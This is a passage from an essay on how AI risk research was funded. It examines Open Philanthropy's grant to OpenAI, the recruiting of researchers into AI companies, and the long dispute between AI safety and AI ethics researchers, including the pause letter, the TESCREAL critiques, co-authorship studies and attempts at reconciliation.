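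Some readers thought Hoffman was being unfair. One doubted that OpenAI needed anyone's approval, since it already had famous founders and could hire whomever it wanted. Another pointed out that OpenAI had not necessarily received the billion dollars it had been pledged. That was a good point, though it supports Hoffman's argument as much as it weakens it. TechCrunch later reported that OpenAI had received only about $133 million in donations, so Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of the total and probably mattered a good deal more than either side thought.

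Defenders of the grant have replied that OpenAI already existed and would have gone to investors sooner without it. That seems likely, but OpenAI would have had to accept investors' terms earlier or do less research in the meantime. Nobody can say with much confidence whether this would have slowed AI down. Karnofsky later agreed that faster progress is bad in one respect, because it leaves less time to prepare.

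Open Philanthropy also disclosed personal ties to OpenAI that would worry most grant committees. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Landau-Taylor's account of these ties matches the disclosure. Amodei and Christiano had also been among the advisers who reviewed MIRI's papers, although Christiano was the most optimistic of them about MIRI. These ties don't prove that friendship decided the grant. But the National Science Foundation would not have sent an application to the applicant's housemate for advice, and the advocates gave up this protection by relying on a small circle of private funders.

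Karnofsky's achievements on the board are hard to assess because little about them is public. By Landau-Taylor's account, he resigned over a conflict of interest after the Amodeis left to found Anthropic, a rival company, and Helen Toner, who had worked for him, took his place. The partnership was meant to give people worried about AI risk some say over how OpenAI was run. They tried to use that influence in earnest in November 2023, when Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and Toner lost her seat.

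Fowler later argued on the forum LessWrong that the grant was bad enough for outsiders to re-examine every major decision involving the people behind it, and named Karnofsky and Christiano. In his 2026 retrospective *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, blames the wider community as well. He writes that people were extremely afraid of criticising the powerful in public, and gave Altman, and to a lesser extent Dario Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years. Hoffman's post is a counterexample, but he was writing as an outsider by then.

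### Recruiting for AI companies

Landau-Taylor also accuses the movement of building a recruiting pipeline for the companies it feared. He says its leaders openly supported this from 2015, when they invited the heads of AI laboratories to speak and recruit at effective altruism conferences, until 2022, when prominent members began to criticise the laboratories in public.

Open Philanthropy's own documents confirm the policy, but not its scale. One benefit it expected from the OpenAI grant was better careers for people who wanted to do safety research. When it assessed MIRI, it saw it as a point in MIRI's favour that the institute generally did not draw researchers away from places where they would probably do more good, such as top AI laboratories. It acknowledged that this view rested mainly on its own and its advisers' intuitions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also describes a pipeline,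 but one that led to universities, think tanks and the federal government as well. Landau-Taylor may be right that the pipeline supplied a substantial share of the laboratories' best researchers, but he gives no figures.

The case for taking these jobs was that safety researchers need to work on the most advanced systems, which only a few companies have. But making a system safer often makes it more useful too. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues showed how to train AI on human judgements. People compare two examples of a system's behaviour and pick the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to score well with that program. They meant this as a step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which did more than any other product to start the present race.

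Ngo describes this as a gradual erosion of the boundary between alignment research and research on making AI more capable. The researchers had some reason to do the work, since AI that ignores what people want would not have been much of an improvement. But in 2017 they could have done this particular work at a university, because it didn't yet require a company's computers. OpenAI could still have used the published method, though it would have had fewer people who knew how to make it work.

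### Alternatives before 2012 and after 2015

Before 2012, the answers to the four questions were mixed. They differed greatly between Bostrom, who could apply to almost any funder, and the Singularity Institute, which had little besides small donors. By 2016, the first two questions were easy to answer. Several backers paid for work on AI safety. FLI and Open Philanthropy explicitly accepted the danger from superintelligent systems, while the Leverhulme Trust and the European Research Council accepted it as part of a wider subject.

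The terms were reasonable too. FLI's grants were small, and a European grant came with the usual reporting, but neither funder asked anyone to help build more powerful AI. Credentials remained the obstacle. A computer scientist with a doctorate could apply to FLI, or look for a post with Russell at Berkeley or at the institutes in Oxford and Cambridge. MIRI's position as an organisation had improved less than one might expect. It could win a modest grant from FLI but still relied on technology money for most of its budget, partly, in Open Philanthropy's assessment, because of its research and manners.

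The OpenAI grant was a different kind of choice because Open Philanthropy already had the money, so nobody can defend it by saying that no one else would pay. The best defence is that the field was short of people and there was little else to spend $30 million on. In 2015 Open Philanthropy needed only $1.2 million to fund all the strongest proposals that FLI's own budget could not cover, and in 2016 MIRI's director said he would stop fundraising altogether if he had a budget of $3 million to $4 million a year and two years' reserves.

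But Open Philanthropy did not have to spend the money by 2020. It could have offered larger grants to the deep learning researchers who had found FLI's grants too small, endowed university posts, or given OpenAI money only for safety research, which OpenAI had originally asked about.

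## Which complaints of AI ethics researchers depended on who paid

Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of data systems, complained about the money going into AI risk nine months before Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI. In *Artificial Intelligence’s White Guy Problem*, published in the New York Times in June 2016, she wrote that warnings from people like Musk and Bostrom had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She called this a distraction, because companies were already building sexism and racism into systems that classify people. She observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and suggested that a cleverer predator might well be the biggest threat to them, while people who already faced discrimination were under threat now.

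Her article contained three complaints that AI ethics researchers have repeated for ten years: billionaires set the agenda, the people who worry about AI risk are too alike, and they draw attention away from present harms. Two later complaints are that these people help the companies they warn about and that their ideas descend from transhumanism and eugenics.

If a university, a government or an ordinary charity had funded the same advocates, with the same ideas, from the start, some of the complaints would be much weaker and others would be just as strong.

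### Ten years of argument

*There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) repeated the point about distraction to readers of Nature that October. The quarrel became more personal after December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Her departure had nothing to do with AI risk. But in 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to warn about that risk, and Campos and Schiff recount that AI ethics researchers asked why he had not spoken up for her. When Rolling Stone asked Hinton about the dangers Gebru had described, he said that machines replacing people as "the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026, written with Serena Oduro) quotes his answer, which is very close to what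 Crawford had predicted such a person would say.

In a 2022 essay for Wired, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, Gebru blamed effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for a race to build harmful AI systems. The two sides clashed directly in March 2023, when FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. The letter had more than 1,800 signatures by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI cited 12 pieces of research in support, including the paper over which Gebru had lost her job.

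Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that she and her three co-authors issued a joint statement agreeing with several of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media, but saying that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls on regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replied that citing authors means claiming their support for one sentence, not for the whole letter.

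In May the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of the leading AI companies signed it. That August, the linguist Emily Bender and DAIR's research director, Alex Hanna, responded in Scientific American with *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography and wage theft by management software as the real threats.

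In 2024 the journal First Monday published a special issue on AI and power that included Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL and a study of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. Jacob Metcalf, one of the issue's editors, told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that reviewers elsewhere had objected to some of these papers for being too negative about people in computing.

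The split was still there in 2025. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship on 6,442 safety or ethics papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. In November 2026, Silva and Oduro repeated the charges about money, eugenics and distraction, and added their own count of papers on safety, ethics and race.

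### Billionaires and the agenda

Musk signed the pause letter, and his foundation gave FLI about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Mitchell said the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". Tegmark found this "hilarious" and replied that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Communications of the ACM lists Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, and reports that the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company did not sign. A pause would have hurt those companies, but it might have suited Musk, who had left OpenAI on bad terms and founded a rival company in 2023.

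The order of events in the early years favours the advocates, since it shows that the donors did not invent the question of AI risk. Yudkowsky had been running an institute for five years when Thiel made his first offer, and Bostrom described his paperclip maximiser two years before James Martin's gift to Oxford. The donors did, however, decide how many people could work on the question.

Later donors also brought in people who had never chosen to work on AI safety. Ahmed told Hendrix that she began her study because of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose FTX Future Fund was giving to AI safety in 2022. Some of the fund's grants paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching. She said they thought of the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere" and did not look into the project behind it.

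FTX went bankrupt that November and the fund dissolved. If Bankman-Fried had been setting the agenda, the work should have changed direction or shrunk, but *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) described the community as "still going strong". This is decent evidence against control by any single patron, but weaker evidence against control by patrons in general, because the field still had another billionaire's money. Open Philanthropy had given it $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff, and kept funding it.

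Very little of this charge would have remained if the first backer had been a research council or the Ford Foundation. Passing a wealthy donor's money through a university would not have been enough, since Martin did that. Government money might not have satisfied every critic either. Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* describes her forthcoming book as an argument against a technological future "that serves only industry and government".

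Public funding would also have made the money easier to trace. When Ahmed presented her research at Princeton, the philosopher Molly Crockett asked whether the community had disclosure rules like those for research funded by the tobacco industry. Ahmed answered that she had instead seen people on web forums advising each other not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

### Attention and present harms

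Bender and Hanna object to the subject itself, so they could have made the same objection if a research council had funded the work. In Roytburg and Miller's account of the reasoning, talent, money and attention are limited, so focusing on unlikely catastrophes leaves less for harms already happening, mostly to marginalised groups. Justice for those groups then has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative risk.

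The charge of distraction would have been stronger if the advocates had won public grants in 2006, because they would have competed for money with the researchers who later made that charge. Thiel's gifts to Yudkowsky took nothing from AI ethics researchers, since he was not choosing between Yudkowsky and a study of biased hiring software. A research council with a fixed budget for the social effects of computing would have had to make that choice.

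AI risk advocates have given two different replies. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both kinds of risk seriously, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said it was sensible to prepare for unlikely events with devastating consequences. But when the news programme Democracy Now! asked Tegmark about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that once people are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". This is true, and it is a serious argument if the chance of extinction is more than tiny, but it is also a fair example of what the critics were complaining about.

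Silva and Oduro's data help show whether attention to present harms has fallen. They had a language model classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, overtaking ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213 a year, and their share of all papers went from about 5% to 6%. The data show no sign that safety crowded out ethics research overall, although the ethics share fell to 4.2% at the seven mainstream conferences.

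Politicians' time is scarcer than space at conferences. Hendrix recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone at one of his AI forums for their estimate of the probability of doom. Ahmed thinks that policymakers who listen to such estimates have less time for problems whose solutions they could test. But Campos and Schiff report that AI ethics has been unusually successful with governments, whose policy documents on AI nearly always include large sections on ethics. The evidence that AI risk has displaced attention to present harms is therefore mixed, and none of it depends on who paid.

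### Helping the companies

The remaining three charges mix money with something else, and people disagree about how much of the trouble came from the money.

Campos and Schiff compare the friendships between AI safety people and AI companies to close friendships between environmental activists and oil executives. They worry that such ties discourage the field's funders from supporting work the companies would find hostile. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety, told Hendrix that the people warning of doom are "the ones who are largely responsible for this predicament". Torres's main example is Yudkowsky, because he helped DeepMind get started. According to Campos and Schiff, he introduced its founders to Thiel.

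Many people on the AI risk side agree with much of this, and Landau-Taylor makes nearly the same criticism. Those who disagree usually reply, as they did about Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI, that the companies would have existed anyway and that it is better to have people inside them who worry about the risks.

A different funder would have removed some of the links. An institute living on research grants would probably not have had a venture investor to introduce to DeepMind's founders. Different funding might also have kept more safety researchers out of the companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* notes that less than a decade ago a university could afford the handful of chips needed to train a language model, so a publicly funded group could have studied the most interesting systems of the time without joining OpenAI.

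AI companies took ideas from the advocates as well as money and staff, and ideas can spread without a rich patron. *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom wrote at a university, helped inspire OpenAI.

Torres argues that the profit motive explains at most half of why the AI companies exist, and that without the TESCREAL ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now". That seems too strong, since some of the scientists who founded the field of AI in the 1950s already hoped to match human intelligence. But if Torres is right, the choice of donors mattered less than other critics suppose, because the same ideas would have inspired the same founders even if the money had come from a government grant.

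### A community of similar people

Ahmed and colleagues made the most careful case that AI safety is a closed community. They studied how it develops and maintains itself through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, gets advice on a career in AI safety, joins a technology company, and posts in the forums where the next student will read about it. Ahmed also kept meeting people wearing effective altruism clothing who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

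*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns, based on the study, that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a fairly small group has a great deal of influence on policy. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials so that outsiders can check the work.

When someone posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one of the community's forums, a reader complained that the blocks of text were too long and the main point was hard to find. A more substantial reply would be that an argument is no less sound because similar people make it, which is true, but similar people are also likely to miss the same mistakes.

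Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in the same depth, so they could not say whether it was any more open. Roytburg and Miller offer a comparison. Among researchers who had written at least two papers, 73.5% of the collaborations involving a safety researcher were with other safety specialists, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. By this measure AI ethics is almost as closed. (Co-authorship says nothing about race, sex or wealth, which were Crawford's main concerns.)

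Whether different funding would have addressed these complaints depends on the funder. Torres complains of a future designed "almost entirely by white men at elite universities like Oxford and in Silicon Valley". More university money would have done little to change this, since philosophy and computer science departments in 2005 were full of such men, and Oxford's appointment panels made it harder to hire anyone unusual. It would have brought more outside review, and probably fewer prize competitions and career programmes, which are easy to run with flexible private money. Funding from disarmament groups or other charities would have changed the field's membership much more.

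### Transhumanism and eugenics

Gebru said at a live event, which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that her interest in writing the TESCREAL paper was primarily "the eugenics angle". Torres said the acronym came about because people like Bostrom belonged to so many of the overlapping movements that listing the connections every time was "just unmanageable".

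Some of the movement's writers define existential catastrophe to include any outcome in which humanity never reaches a vast, technologically enhanced future. They also count enhanced descendants as part of humanity, so our own species could disappear without what they would call human extinction. Torres argued to Hendrix that avoiding an existential catastrophe in this sense would itself be a catastrophe for most people. Silva and Oduro take the argument about the movement's ancestry further, saying that a movement with roots in ranking people by intelligence will naturally treat racism as too small a problem to count as a catastrophe.

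Definitions like these are a good reason to ask what someone means by "existential risk", but they weaken the basic warning much less, because an AI that killed everyone would be a disaster under either definition. The warning also has other sources. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, writing in 1960 that the catastrophe of machine dominance would come nearer as machines operated "at a higher and higher psychological level". People can share Wiener's worry without wanting to live for ever or colonise space. Brennan's doubt about whether the TESCREAL label explains anything applies here too, since a shared intellectual origin does not show that people believe the same things.

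The complaint about the field's transhumanist origins would have applied whoever paid. The early advocates did not get their transhumanism from their donors, since Bostrom was helping to organise the movement years before anyone funded an institute for him. Public funders would not necessarily have screened it out, either. The European Union's grant was for research on human enhancement, a core transhumanist interest.

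A public programme with an open call for proposals would probably have brought in researchers who had never heard of transhumanism, as FLI's competition did in 2015, and they might soon have outnumbered the founders. People who think rich donors picked grantees for a shared outlook will see this as a lost chance to dilute that outlook, while those who think almost nobody else was interested before 2012 will reply that there were few such researchers to attract.

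### AI ethics researchers had patrons too

AI ethics researchers also started out with money from technology companies. In 2017 Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who worked at Google, founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, and its early funders included Google and Microsoft. The ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Kate Crawford* describes her as both a co-founder of AI Now and a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. Data & Society, a New York institute that studies technology's social effects, began with a gift from Microsoft.

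University researchers were in a similar position. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's old methods of influencing science. It found that at four leading universities, more than half of the AI professors whose funding could be traced had taken money from large technology companies. Bender and Hanna make the same complaint about academic groups with "disproportionate industry funding". Universities were mostly an independent backer for this subject in 2005, but ten years later a professor of AI was quite likely to have company funding.

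Some of these institutes later found other funding. AI Now stopped taking corporate donations. When Gebru started DAIR in December 2021, a year after she left Google, she had $3.7 million from the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and the Kapor Center. The Kapor Center's money came from software, but the other three foundations' money came from cars, insurance and finance. The $3.7 million would have funded the Singularity Institute at its 2011 size for about seven years.

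This history offers evidence both for and against the claim that early advocates had few other sources of money. Discrimination by computers is much easier to explain to a foundation than an intelligence explosion, yet people who studied it still took company money first. That makes it harder to believe that the early advocates went to rich technologists mainly because they shared a world view. Technology money was the easiest funding to get for anyone who studied computers. On the other hand, large foundations did fund AI ethics research once people with strong reputations asked them, and Ford and MacArthur existed throughout the advocates' early years. But their support for DAIR does not show that they would have backed work on superintelligence in 2005, especially from people without Gebru's standing.

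Crawford called AI risk a distraction while Microsoft was paying her, and Microsoft Research lists the article on its website. Data & Society responded to the warnings of 2023 with *AI Harms Are Already Here*, which declared that "we don’t need the industry to set forth the values" for AI. Early help from Microsoft doesn't seem to have constrained either of them much. But Google, which had paid for a team on AI ethics for years, fell out with Gebru over a paper that criticised the kind of product Google was building.

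This suggests that patrons interfere most when research threatens their business. In 2006 Thiel and the Singularity Institute's other donors had no AGI company to protect, so they had little reason to interfere, and there is no sign that they did. This changed once Thiel and Tallinn had invested in DeepMind and Open Philanthropy had a seat on OpenAI's board. Critics who date the problem from the first donations are probably dating it too early.

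### Attempts at reconciliation

In 2018 Seth Baum, who ran a small institute on catastrophic risks, proposed that the camps focused on near-term and long-term AI stop arguing over that difference. He thought the more important division was between researchers who build AI out of intellectual curiosity and those who care what it does to society. This division would put people worried about discrimination and people worried about extinction on the same side, and both would gain if more AI researchers felt responsible for the effects of their work.

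Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in Nature Machine Intelligence the next year that the division was a mistake, because the near-term and long-term problems are connected. Both worked in Cambridge, where Cave directed the centre that the Leverhulme Trust had paid for. In 2020 Jess Whittlestone, another researcher there, and Carina Prunkl wrote a paper that broke the disagreement into separate questions. They asked whether a person cares more about today's AI or future AI, immediate or distant effects, certain or uncertain harms, and extreme risks or risks of every size. Someone who worried about uncertain harms from today's systems, for example, would fit neither camp.

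Several peacemakers came, probably not by coincidence, from a centre whose funder did not make researchers choose between present and future AI, so people working on either could share a budget. A few people at one university are a small sample, but they are the closest we have to a real case of how an ordinary charity's funding might have worked out.

The proposals had little visible effect. The hostile exchanges of 2022 and 2023 came afterwards, even though the two sides agreed on some of the policies in the pause letter. In Roytburg and Miller's network, 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, so most of those connections could be lost if a few people left. The gap between the fields may be narrower than it looks from the co-authorship figures, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used some vocabulary from both.

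Part of the remaining difficulty is how to define "safety". If AI safety includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, then it includes research on discrimination. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition conflicts with how many AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their work. Silva and Oduro deliberately used a narrower definition because AI companies use it to decide which risks require action.

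Some problems concern both AI safety and AI ethics. Developers train filters as a safety measure to stop language models from producing abuse, but several studies have found that these filters discriminate against speakers of African American English by mistaking their ordinary sentences for insults more often. Yet of the 254 papers on race that Silva and Oduro found, only three described the harm as a safety issue.
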